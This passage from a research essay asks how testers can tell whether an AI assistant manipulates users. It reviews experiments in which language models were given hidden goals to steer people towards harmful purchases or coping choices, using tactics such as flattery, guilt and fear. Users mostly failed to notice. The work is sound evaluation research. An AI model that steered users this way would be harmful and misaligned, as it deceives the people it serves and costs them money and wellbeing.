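If the assistant can change what an employee wants, it can presumably also change what she wants to want. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might influence users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. The pension assistant could spend a month telling her that sensible investors welcome a challenge, and then ask whether she would like one. To check her permission, a tester would need to know how she feels about having acquired that attitude, but the assistant may have influenced that answer too. The tester could repeat this check with no obvious place to stop, and few people have any opinion about their preferences at the third or fourth level.

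A defender can reply that no one chooses all her goals without outside influence, so it is unreasonable to require a verdict that nobody shaped. The tester needs some evidence that the endorsement doesn't depend on one moment or one wording. She can ask before first use, after the choice and again after an explanation. She can have somebody other than the assistant ask, and can ask some employees what they would permit and others what they would forbid. If the answers agree, the assistant or a particular question is less likely to have produced them.

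An employee who is asked three times may just try to sound consistent, so the tester can randomly split employees into three groups and ask each group at a different moment. Suppose 70% consent beforehand, 85% approve afterwards and 60% approve after the explanation. The tester can't tell who would have said yes every time, but she can work out limits on their share. The shares saying no are 30%, 15% and 40%, so at most 85% would have said no at least once, and at least 15% would have said yes at all three moments. The upper limit is 60%, because only 60% approved after the explanation. A company that advertised only the 85% approval afterwards would leave out most of this uncertainty.

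Users' agreement also can't rule out an influence that came before they were asked any questions. If an employer has praised the house fund for ten years, its employees may consent to the assistant's methods, approve of them afterwards and be unmoved by the explanation.

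## Judging the quality of the decision and the harm

If the house fund holds the same shares as the outside fund and charges more, buying it costs employees money, even if they approve of the assistant's influence. Under the fifth standard, an assistant passes only if the people who use it decide at least as well as they would have without it. Researchers who evaluate AI systems sometimes call a bad result "outcome harm" and harm in the method of influence "process harm".

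Suppose both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, and the outside fund charges 0.2% while the house fund charges 0.8%. After 30 years, £10,000 would grow to about £40,800 in the outside fund and £34,400 in the house fund. A tester can see that the house fund is the worse buy without knowing what an employee wanted beforehand or reading her conversation with the assistant.

Testers can judge a decision by this standard whenever one option is dominated, meaning that it is worse in some respect and better in none. They can also check whether someone misunderstood a fact that mattered to the choice, and they can sometimes measure how much that person lost through a mistake. The standard also lets them credit a system for changing people's choices when the new choices are better.

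### Experiments with a right answer

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which the British government originally set up, tested whether AI advice protects people from well-known biases. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US responded to invented scenarios online. BIT randomly assigned them to no AI, an optional chat with a language model, a compulsory chat, or a compulsory chat with a model that asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

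In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for their club's annual meeting when the local library offered a free room with better facilities and easier parking. Half read that they had already paid the hotel a non-refundable £300. The rest read that they had paid a £30 deposit and would owe another £270 on the day. The library is the better choice in both versions, because the money already spent is gone either way. Without AI, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the larger payment, compared with 16 points higher with the compulsory chat.

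A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. If everybody chose the hotel in both versions, the gap would be zero and everybody would be wrong. BIT's regression estimates imply roughly these shares for the hotel:

| | After paying £30 | After paying £300 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23% | 52% |
| Compulsory chat | 16% | 32% |
| Compulsory chat with the reflective model | 30% | 53% |

Among people who had paid £300, the ordinary model caused a shift of about 20 points away from the hotel. By this standard the shift is an improvement, and we can judge that without knowing what participants wanted before the chat. The reflective model also appears to narrow the gap between the £300 and £30 groups slightly, though BIT could not distinguish this from chance, but only because more people made the wrong choice after paying £30. A tester who measured only how much the frame mattered might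 have counted this as an improvement.

The ordinary model also helped in a scenario about a taxi driver taking a passenger to catch a flight. An accurate app shows that 15% of drivers on the express route arrive late, compared with 11% on the industrial route. All participants read that they had taken the industrial route, and half also read that they got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed the flight. One bad journey gives little reason to switch routes, but without AI, the express route was 32 points more popular among participants who read about the missed flight than among the others. With the compulsory chat, the difference was 10 points.

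In a third test, participants estimated how many babies are born in the US each day, after comparing the answer with a number they knew was random. Without AI, raising that number from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000. The compulsory chat cut the increase to about 2,000. The true figure is about 9,900, so the increase without AI was more than twice the true figure.

Uneven dropout makes these results less certain. Only 70% of participants with the compulsory chat and 65% of those with the reflective model finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. People who finished differed from those who gave up, for example in age and income. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could make some effects much smaller or reverse them. The choices were also hypothetical, and BIT detected no benefit in two later scenarios where nobody had AI.

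AI advice can also make decisions worse. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, tested systems that retrieve documents and then have a language model answer from them. In the manipulated version, some documents were corrupted and the model had instructions to reframe the evidence. The decisions were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. Manipulation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and that of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28 points. These are the largest drops, so the typical effect may be smaller.

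Even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation, and the false-positive rate was 30%. If half of all such systems were manipulated, a third of people's suspicions would therefore be wrong. After receiving new evidence, 40% of people corrected their initial decisions, compared with 93% of the agents. A tester who relied on users to notice and repair the damage would miss much of it, but she could measure the fall in accuracy directly.

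### From wrong choices to losses

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document people's mistakes than to measure how serious they are. They define the loss, which they call regret, by comparing what people chose with the best option for each of them. For people who share the same preferences, it is:

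regret = sum over the options of (chance of choosing the option) × (value of the best option − value of that option)

Suppose an assistant moves 15 employees in 100 into a fund that leaves each of them £20 worse off. The average loss is 15% × £20 = £3 per employee. Now suppose another assistant makes a false claim that moves only 2 in 100 but costs each of them £10,000. It changes fewer choices, but the average loss is 2% × £10,000 = £200 per employee, about 67 times as much.

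Manski and Sheshinski point out that Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem gives no evidence about the size of any loss. Someone who is risk-neutral, and so cares only about the average number of lives saved, has zero regret whichever programme she chooses.

The same reasoning applies to false beliefs. In one of their medical cases, a patient can have aggressive treatment or careful monitoring, and treatment is better if her risk of illness is above some threshold, say 10%. A patient who believes her risk is 40% when it is really 15% is badly misinformed, but she would choose treatment either way. A patient who believes her risk is 9% when it is really 11% is almost right, but she chooses monitoring, the worse option. Her mistake probably does her little harm, since the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. A tester who measures only how far a system moves beliefs from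 the truth can therefore misjudge the harm.

Knowing how good the options are on average doesn't help much either. Suppose the house fund suits 60% of employees and the outside fund suits 50%. It could be that both funds suit 10% of employees and only one suits each of the other 90%. The share who choose a suitable fund could then be anywhere from 10%, if those 90% all choose the wrong fund, to 100%, if they all choose the right one. Seeing the house fund's share rise from 40% to 55% doesn't let the tester work out which end of that range is closer to the truth. She needs to know which employees chose which fund, and which funds suited them.

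Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to work out the best policy for them. Testers can often establish that an assistant pushed people into a dominated option, but for the same reason they will seldom be able to calculate the assistant's total effect on everyone's welfare.

### Testing patient decision aids

Medical researchers have tried to judge decisions without assuming that one option is right for everyone. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes treatment or screening options and helps patients work out what matters to them. Because these aids don't recommend an option, a rise in the number of operations doesn't show whether they succeeded or failed. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* lists knowledge, realistic expectations, and agreement between the patient's values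 and her choice as measures of decision quality.

The latest review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey, Lewis and colleagues compared decision aids with usual care:

| Measure | Result with a decision aid |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher |
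| Patients with an accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower |
| Feeling unclear about personal values | 7.9 points lower |
| Patients who left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many |
| Informed choices that matched the patient's values | 1.75 times as many |
| Regret about the decision | no difference |

These results are impressive, especially for knowledge and risk, where the reviewers had high confidence in the evidence. They had only moderate confidence in the figure for matching values because, as Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains, only 21 of the 209 trials supplied results on it. Jordan's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (2024) reports that none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. The evidence that the aids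 inform patients is therefore much clearer than the evidence that patients end up with the health they wanted.

Two rows of the table, on feeling uninformed and feeling unclear about values, come from measures of decisional conflict, which is a patient's uncertainty about a decision and the causes of that uncertainty. The questionnaires include items such as "Did you feel sure about what to choose?" According to *The comparative effectiveness of decision aids in diverse populations*, patients who score under 25 tend to carry out their decisions, and those who score over 37.5 tend to delay. But a patient can feel sure and still be wrong. An AI assistant that confidently told her something false might well lower her decisional conflict. A knowledge test would detect the false belief if it covered that fact.

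Standards for decision aids also require a balanced presentation, because a slanted one could affect patients' preferences. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* reports that there is little clarity about what balance is or how to determine it. Balance could mean giving two treatments equal space, but that could mislead patients if one is much worse. Even a list of three benefits and three risks for each treatment depends on someone's judgement about which ones to include.

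### When asking about values changes them

Agreement between a choice and the patient's values looks like the best of these measures because it takes account of what she wants, but it again raises the problem of finding a reference preference. According to the body that sets standards for decision aids, the aids help patients to "construct, clarify, and communicate" their values (*Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*). If an aid helps to construct the values, a match between them and the patient's choice isn't independent evidence that the aid served her well.

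Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying values*, describe a study of men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within a few hours, almost all of them changed which features they said affected their decision, even though they had already discussed it with a urologist and a radiation oncologist.

Some aids ask patients about their values, for instance by having them rate the features of each treatment or divide points between them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled the trials of such methods and found that choices that conflicted with stated values were 4 percentage points less common with them (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The most successful methods calculated which option best fitted a patient's ratings. This may have helped patients to apply values they really held. But a patient who sees that her ratings fit surgery best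 may choose surgery for that reason, and the agreement will then be high even if she gave the ratings hastily.

Several trials in the review suggest that asking people about their preferences can change their answers. In two trials on colorectal cancer screening, having people choose between a series of hypothetical tests influenced which feature they called most important, but not how clear they felt about their values or whether they intended to be screened. In a trial with 700 women who had a close relative with breast or ovarian cancer, discussing a genetic test led them to rate its risks and limitations as more important and its benefits as less important. The change in ratings doesn't show whether the women understood the test better or the discussion was slanted.

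Recording values before the patient sees the aid avoids this influence but may capture views formed with little information. It can also bias the results in one direction. Patients with advanced cancer are far more likely to move from wanting aggressive treatment to wanting comfort than the reverse, according to *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*. A patient who wants every possible treatment in March may choose comfort care in May. A tester who used the March answer would wrongly conclude that her care went against her wishes.

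Sometimes a patient's stated values don't favour either option. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients, living as long as possible had a median rating of 10 out of 10, and so did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Those aims can conflict near the end of life, so a patient who rates both at 10 hasn't said which treatment she would choose. Some of the ratings were also barely related to the treatments patients said they preferred.

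Researchers have to make further decisions to turn such answers into a measure of agreement. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* reports a trial on a hypothetical choice between surgery and radiotherapy, in which the researchers devised their measure after collecting the data. For some participants, they inferred the expected treatment from the feature ranked first, or from the second if the first was a high chance of survival. The trial found no improvement in how clear people felt about their values. It did find better agreement, but a different rule might have given a different result.

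One way to find out whether questions affect people is to leave them out for some participants. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, a trial with 585 women at high risk, had two control groups that did not see the decision aid, only one of which answered questions about preventive drugs at the start. Comparing the two groups three months later estimates the effect of the questions alone. The pension tester could do the same by asking only half the employees in each group about their values before they choose.

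### What European law requires

The final text of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It broadly keeps the conditions in the draft quoted earlier: an impaired ability to make an informed decision, a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, whether harm is significant depends partly on its severity, duration and reversibility.

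An experiment can help assess the condition about the decision, but it usually can't identify the people affected. If 55% of employees choose the house fund with the assistant and 40% choose it without, then at least 15 in every 100 employees who used the assistant chose the fund because of it. That is 27% of those who chose the fund. The share could be as high as 100% if everyone who would have chosen the fund without the assistant switched away from it. The result is strong evidence that the assistant changes decisions in general, but weak evidence that it changed a particular employee's decision.

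The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers traders' dealings with consumers, whether or not they use AI. Its test also depends on whether a practice impairs an informed decision and leads to a purchase the consumer would not otherwise have made, but it does not require significant harm. The directive covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, so a company whose assistant mentioned the outside fund's 18% loss but left out the house fund's 24% loss might break the rules even if each customer lost only a few pounds. Practices are normally judged by their effect on the average consumer. The directive states that this is not a statistical test, so a court would still have to use its own judgement about an experiment's results.

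The EU's Court of Justice considered framing in the Compass Banca case (C-646/22), which concerned an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. In 2024 the Court held that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but that cognitive biases may still impair their decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not always unfair. Showing that a presentation changes choices is therefore not enough to show that it is unlawful.

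In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that the draft Act protect preferences as well as behaviour. They worried that a system could distort someone's preferences now and change her behaviour much later, when nobody would connect the two. For example, an assistant might spend a year making employees afraid of shares before any of them had to choose a fund. The proposal would address a gap, but a regulator would have to distinguish distortion from an ordinary change of mind, often without a reliable record of what people originally wanted.

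They also suggest that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. Testers can check the first two with questions about the funds and their fees. Checking the other two again raises the disputes about which methods count as manipulation and how much a user must know about those methods.

### Choices without a right answer

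The BIT trial included a choice that this standard can't fully judge. Participants could subscribe to a magazine's online edition for £43 or to both the print and online editions for £92. Half were also offered the print edition alone for £92, a decoy because the same money buys both editions. Without AI, about 78% chose the online subscription when there was no decoy and 68% when there was one. With the compulsory chat, the figures were about 85% and 55%, so the advice made choices depend more on the decoy.

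In user testing, BIT found that the model sometimes gave inconsistent advice. Without the decoy, it warned that the expensive subscription might be a pricing trick. With the decoy, it identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription, because that option compared so well with the decoy. The advice did badly by the standard that choices should be stable under every frame. A tester judging decision quality can object to anyone buying the decoy, but she can't say whether 55% or 85% is the better share for the online subscription without knowing how many participants would pay £49 more to read on paper.

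Consistent answers to moral questions aren't necessarily correct either. BIT asked whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of the train to save five. Among people who considered the diversion first, those with the reflective model gave more similar answers to the two questions. They may have noticed a real similarity between the cases. But BIT notes that a follower of Kant has a reason to treat the cases differently, because pushing the man uses him as a means.

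Attitudes to risk cause the same difficulty with pensions. Moving an employee from bonds to shares will probably raise both her average return and her chance of a large loss. A tester can use the regret formula to judge whether this is a good trade only if the tester already knows how much the employee minds risk. Manski and Sheshinski assume that everyone has a stable preference to put into the formula, but an employee who forms her attitude to risk while talking to the assistant may not have one.

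The standard is also weak at catching deception that causes no loss, such as when an assistant invents a scandal that steers an employee into a fund that suits her. A tester who counts only losses would have to pass the assistant, but would fail it if the test also required the employee to understand her options accurately.

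## Can experiments tell steering from informing?

If manipulation shifted choices further than honest information does, a tester might still catch a lie that causes no loss by treating an unusually large shift as a warning sign. She would not have to decide how much fear or flattery is acceptable. Conversely, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if manipulative techniques reliably predicted changes in what people believe and do, developers could estimate a model's effect on users before release by counting the techniques it uses.

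Experiments may struggle to tell steering from informing because true information can also shift choices enormously, and it should. If the outside fund has just tripled its fees, an assistant that mentions this will probably move more employees than one that flatters them. Researchers therefore need experiments in which information can't explain the shift, and these are hard to design. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation by an AI system, even for people with internal access to the model.

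### Signals that contain no information

One approach is to alter a system's predictions at random. Suppose a recommender predicts that a viewer will give a programme three stars, and researchers randomly decide whether to add a star before showing her the prediction. If viewers who see four stars then rate the programme higher than viewers who see three, the extra star has changed their ratings without giving them any information about the programme or their own tastes.

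*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them about television programmes. Altered predictions shifted people's own ratings in the same direction. The paper describes the effect as continuous and linear, so a larger alteration produced a proportionally larger shift. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) treats such shifts as biases and investigates ways of displaying ratings that might reduce them.

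The weakness of the test is that viewers had reason to believe the signal. Someone who can't decide whether a programme deserves three stars or four may sensibly give some weight to a system that usually predicts her tastes well. Suppose she gives it a weight of 20%:

rating = 0.8 × her own impression + 0.2 × displayed prediction

Adding one star to the display then raises her rating by 0.2, and adding one and a half raises it by 0.3. Sensible averaging would therefore produce a straight line too, so the shape of the effect doesn't show that she made a mistake. This defence is less convincing for a programme she has just watched, since it is unclear what she could learn from a recommender about her own enjoyment.

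The evidence that recommendations inform people is stronger for things they haven't tried yet. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment that randomised which films users saw recommended and collected their beliefs about films. It concludes that providing information is a major part of how recommendations influence people. There was also some evidence that information about one film affected beliefs about others, which makes sense if users were learning from the recommendations.

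Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried a more personal signal. They asked online participants whether a donated kidney should go to a patient with a longer life expectancy or one with more dependent children. Participants also read an assessment of their own values, which the researchers had picked at random but presented as coming from an AI model.

In the first study, 91 participants made ten choices, read the assessment and then made the same choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. The second study had 322 participants, and those who received an assessment read it before choosing. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the longer-lived patient in 56% of choices, compared with 45% for people who read no assessment. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p =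 0.056). The opposite assessment, that they cared more about dependents, had no clear effect.

The third study, with 369 participants, varied the supposed source of the assessment. Participants favoured life expectancy in 40% of their choices without an assessment, 45% when it was attributed to "AI" and 60% when it was attributed to "expert psychologists". Only the effect of the assessment attributed to psychologists was clearly distinguishable from chance.

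These results fit the idea that people are easier to influence before they have formed a preference. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants in the first study may have settled on a rule during their first ten choices. But the second study also changed the wording of the assessment and made the choices more complex, so the order may not explain the different results.

The effect of the source makes it hard to call the shift manipulation because of its size, since people who weigh evidence by its source would also respond more to psychologists. A good objection to the assessments is that they were false. We know this from the researchers' explanation of how they produced them, and the assessments would have been just as false if nobody's choices had changed.

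A researcher could tell participants that the signal is random, so that they have no reason to believe it. BIT did this with the number it showed people before asking about American births, and their estimates still moved. It is hard to defend following a number you know is random. But we can learn little about assistants from this design, because nobody would consult an adviser they knew was giving random answers.

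### An honest adviser as the comparison

A second approach compares a dishonest adviser with an honest one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three versions of an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant worked through three hypothetical scenarios about either shopping (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a conflict with a close friend).

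Every scenario had four options. The researchers designed one to be best and three to be harmful. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the shopper's needs and budget, and a low-priced one with a hidden, costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same goal plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, talked with their agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. These are the changes in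 which option they rated highest, as shares of all cases:

| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: shifted towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: shifted towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

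The average ratings moved in the same directions. In the shopping scenarios, the rating of the best option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 with the neutral agent. It fell from 6.4 to 5.8 with the manipulative agent and from 6.5 to 5.2 with the agent that also had tactics. The option that the manipulative agents secretly promoted gained about 1.5 points with the agent without tactics and 1.7 with the agent that had them, but only 0.2 with the neutral agent.

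The neutral agent controls for everything that comes with a long conversation about the options, including a second look at them, the experience of talking to an AI and the instability of people's ratings. With the manipulative agent, 61.4% of cases shifted to a harmful option, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The count includes people who switched from one harmful option to another.) The hidden goal therefore accounts for a difference of about 33 percentage points. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the neutral agent was also biased.

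Comparing a helpful agent with one that has a hidden goal of selling doesn't control for the information each gives users. The helpful agent will mention the cost of the subscription, whereas the selling agent may leave it out. The two agents gave different advice and presumably presented different facts. The comparison is good evidence that a hidden goal can harm users, but it can't show how much of the harm came from missing facts and how much from the agent's persuasive manner.

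Comparing the two manipulative agents seems more promising, since they had the same goal and only one had the list of tactics. The list made no detectable difference to how many people shifted to a harmful option. This doesn't show that tactics are ineffective, because the agent without the list could invent its own and was instructed to consider the vulnerabilities associated with the user's personality.

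Participants' opinions were a poor indicator of which agent they had used. In the shopping scenarios, 98% of those with the neutral agent described it as helpful, but so did 87% of those with the manipulative agent and 79% of those with the tactical one.

Sabour and colleagues supplied the reference preference themselves. Each scenario came with a scripted request that described a fictional user's needs and, in the shopping scenarios, a budget. They could therefore say which option was best without asking what participants wanted, but a participant who switched products hadn't necessarily abandoned a preference of her own.

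### Two ways of steering the same model

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy (such as police use of live facial recognition), a choice between two invented funds or a choice between two invented health supplements.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six one-sided cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with a model that secretly argued for one side. Its instructions were either to use manipulative techniques (explicit steering) or only to pursue the hidden goal without deception (non-explicit steering).

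The researchers measured belief in two ways. A belief flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side that the model or cards favoured. It strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The published counts give these shares of eligible participants:

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
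|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Participants also had two chances in each domain to act on their views. In one domain, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In another, they could ask for financial advice and invest a bonus. In the third, they could ask for health advice and give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Talking to the model had a detectable effect on only two of these six measures. About 40% were willing to sign the petition after talking to the model, compared with 34% after reading the cards, and about 61% invested the bonus, compared with 52%. Some of the stakes were fictional, such as the organisations that would receive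 the donations, but participants learned this only afterwards.

On nine of the twelve measures across the three domains, the researchers detected no difference between explicit and non-explicit steering. One exception was strengthened belief in finance. The other two were measures of belief in health, where the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging. Participants in the health domain did find the model more repetitive and less helpful. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. This is another reason to be careful about comparing a model's influence across domains, since a model looks more influential when the cards are less persuasive.

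### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues define a model's propensity as how often it uses manipulative techniques and its efficacy as its effect on people. Under explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight techniques, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

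These figures come only from the policy conversations, where a model that used techniques more than three times as often had no detectably greater effect on any of the four measures. Nobody counted the techniques in finance and health, where explicit steering sometimes did have a greater effect, so we can't tell whether more frequent use of techniques explains those exceptions.

The policy result is good evidence against a huge effect of techniques on how often beliefs flip, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, such as five percentage points. Beliefs flipped in 49% of eligible cases under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. With roughly 500 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9 percentage points.

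Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to change when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources of information around them, such as the news. These results don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign individual techniques at random or correct for testing many associations at once, so these patterns are best treated as ideas for further experiments.

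The differences between countries also need careful interpretation. Results from India differed from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the health and policy domains, for instance, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though fewer of their beliefs strengthened. But these comparisons pool the conditions, so they may show only that people in some countries change their answers or sign petitions more readily, whatever the source of persuasion. The policies and some of the funds also differed between countries. To show that the model itself has more influence in India, a researcher would have to compare the difference between the model and card conditions across countries. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a test in one country applies everywhere.

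### Using a language model to read the transcripts

Thousands of conversations are too many for people to code by hand, so Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for the techniques. When they tested it on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, it was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, its labels matched human labels only 57% of the time.

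People found the hard cases difficult too. Experts' agreement with the model was 0.15, and their agreement with lay readers was −0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Akbulut and colleagues find it reassuring that experts agreed more with the model than with lay readers, but 0.15 is very low. The definitions may be part of the problem. For example, the definition of appeals to fear requires "excessive" negative emotion, and reasonable readers will disagree about what is excessive.

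Coding errors probably don't explain the gap between the two kinds of steering. If the coder makes the same kinds of error in both conditions, then:

observed gap = true gap × (share of real cases it catches − share of innocent responses it flags)

If it catches 94% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other cases, a true gap of 24 points would appear as about 21, close to the observed 21.5. Such errors would also weaken any association between techniques and outcomes, which may be one reason the associations were so mixed.

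The researchers also generated conversations in which a second model played the participant. When the model's only instruction was to help this simulated user decide, the coder flagged 1.9% of responses as manipulative, so it doesn't seem to flag responses indiscriminately. But the rates under steering were 22.3% and 64.5%, more than double those with real people. A developer who tested only on simulated users might badly overestimate how often a model would manipulate real ones.

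### What moved the participants?

The experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues can't show whether a participant's first rating was a settled preference. In the finance, health and shopping scenarios, people rated products they had first seen a minute earlier. Some will have answered 55 because they had no view, and a later answer of 45 may mean no more than the first. Views about facial recognition are more likely to predate the experiment, but a single rating doesn't show how firm they were. The control groups remove this instability from the average effect but don't show whose preferences were stable.

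In finance, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how they would divide the money *to maximise profit* over five years, so the first rating wasn't exactly a preference. A participant who changed her answer after hearing more about the funds may have revised a forecast, as one would expect of someone who is learning.

The designs also can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of technique. A steered model may appeal to fear and cite a true statistic in the same response. The cards don't provide a suitable comparison, because they contain six fixed arguments, while a model can answer questions and add new material. Other research suggests that facts account for much of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the factual richness of a model's responses mattered more than personalisation or model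 size. If so, a large shift may often mean that the assistant supplied a lot of information, though not necessarily accurate or balanced information.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues has the same limitation. One chatbot only placed sponsored titles first and kept to the books' original descriptions, while another pushed those titles with both arguments and pressure. Although sponsorship was random, a reader may have heard something true and appealing about a sponsored book that she didn't hear about the others.

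In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the assistant argues for an answer the researchers assigned, whether or not it is correct, and is allowed to lie. This design can test whether the size of a shift in people's answers reveals dishonesty. An assistant arguing for a wrong answer usually can't rely on sound reasons, as it could for a correct one. If assistants arguing for correct and wrong answers moved people equally far, a tester who saw only the size of the shift could not tell which kind had caused it.

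### The same facts, with and without the technique

The missing comparison would hold the facts constant and vary only the technique. In the pension case, a tester could write one reply that sets out the fees, returns and risks of both funds, and a second of the same length that gives the same facts in the same order but adds flattery or an appeal to guilt. She would then randomly assign each employee to receive the plain reply, the second reply or no advice.

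Suppose 40% of employees choose the house fund without advice and 55% choose it after the reply with the technique, as in the original example. The group with the plain reply shows where the 15 points came from:

| Share choosing the house fund | No advice | Facts only | Facts and technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly informing | 40% | 52% | 55% |
| Mostly steering | 40% | 41% | 55% |

In the first case, the facts account for 12 points and the technique for 3. In the second, the facts account for 1 point and the technique for 14. A tester without the middle group would see the same 15-point shift in both.

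The experiment would have to be large to detect a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point effect, the tester would need about 200 employees in each of the two groups with advice. For the 3-point effect, she would need about 4,300 per group.

The tester can often add flattery or guilt without changing what an employee hears about the funds, but keeping the facts the same is harder with the many techniques that make claims of their own. "Most of your colleagues chose this fund" applies social pressure, but it may also be true and relevant. "This offer ends tonight" may be true or false. For techniques like these, the tester should compare a true claim with a false one and check what employees believe afterwards. A frightening tone can also suggest that a risk is high, so she should ask both groups to estimate the risk.

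Conversations add another difficulty, because an employee who feels flattered may ask different questions and so receive different facts. Researchers could avoid this by testing a single reply. They could also have one model draft every answer and a second model rewrite it, using the technique for some employees and plain language for the others, while independent readers check that the claims still match. The drafts will begin to diverge after the first exchange, so the comparison would be cleanest for the opening reply.

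*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) comes close to this design. Its 120 participants each completed twelve tasks, some with manipulative replies and others with neutral replies of comparable meaning. The researchers varied the intensity of the manipulation and balanced the order of the conditions. Differences between people matter less because everyone saw both kinds of reply, but an obviously manipulative reply in one task could make a participant suspicious in the next. Replies of comparable meaning can also differ in the facts they give, especially when the manipulative one uses social proof, one of the techniques tested. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) keeps the manipulative agent the same and varies whether participants see annotations that expose its tactics, which tests whether people can resist a technique once they recognise it.

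If the technique added nothing in the experiment, even a tester who judges only outcomes should hesitate to ignore it, because it might still work on people who know less about pensions than these employees or have nobody else to ask.

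## Do the shifts last, and do they survive disclosure?

Most of the steering experiments ended within minutes of the conversation. An employee who rates the house fund higher at that point may have come to prefer it. But she may also have given an answer that could easily have gone the other way, or changed her rating only because she didn't know the assistant was influencing her. A tester can begin to separate these possibilities by measuring how steady people's answers are, asking again later, and telling some employees about the influence.

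### Unsteady answers

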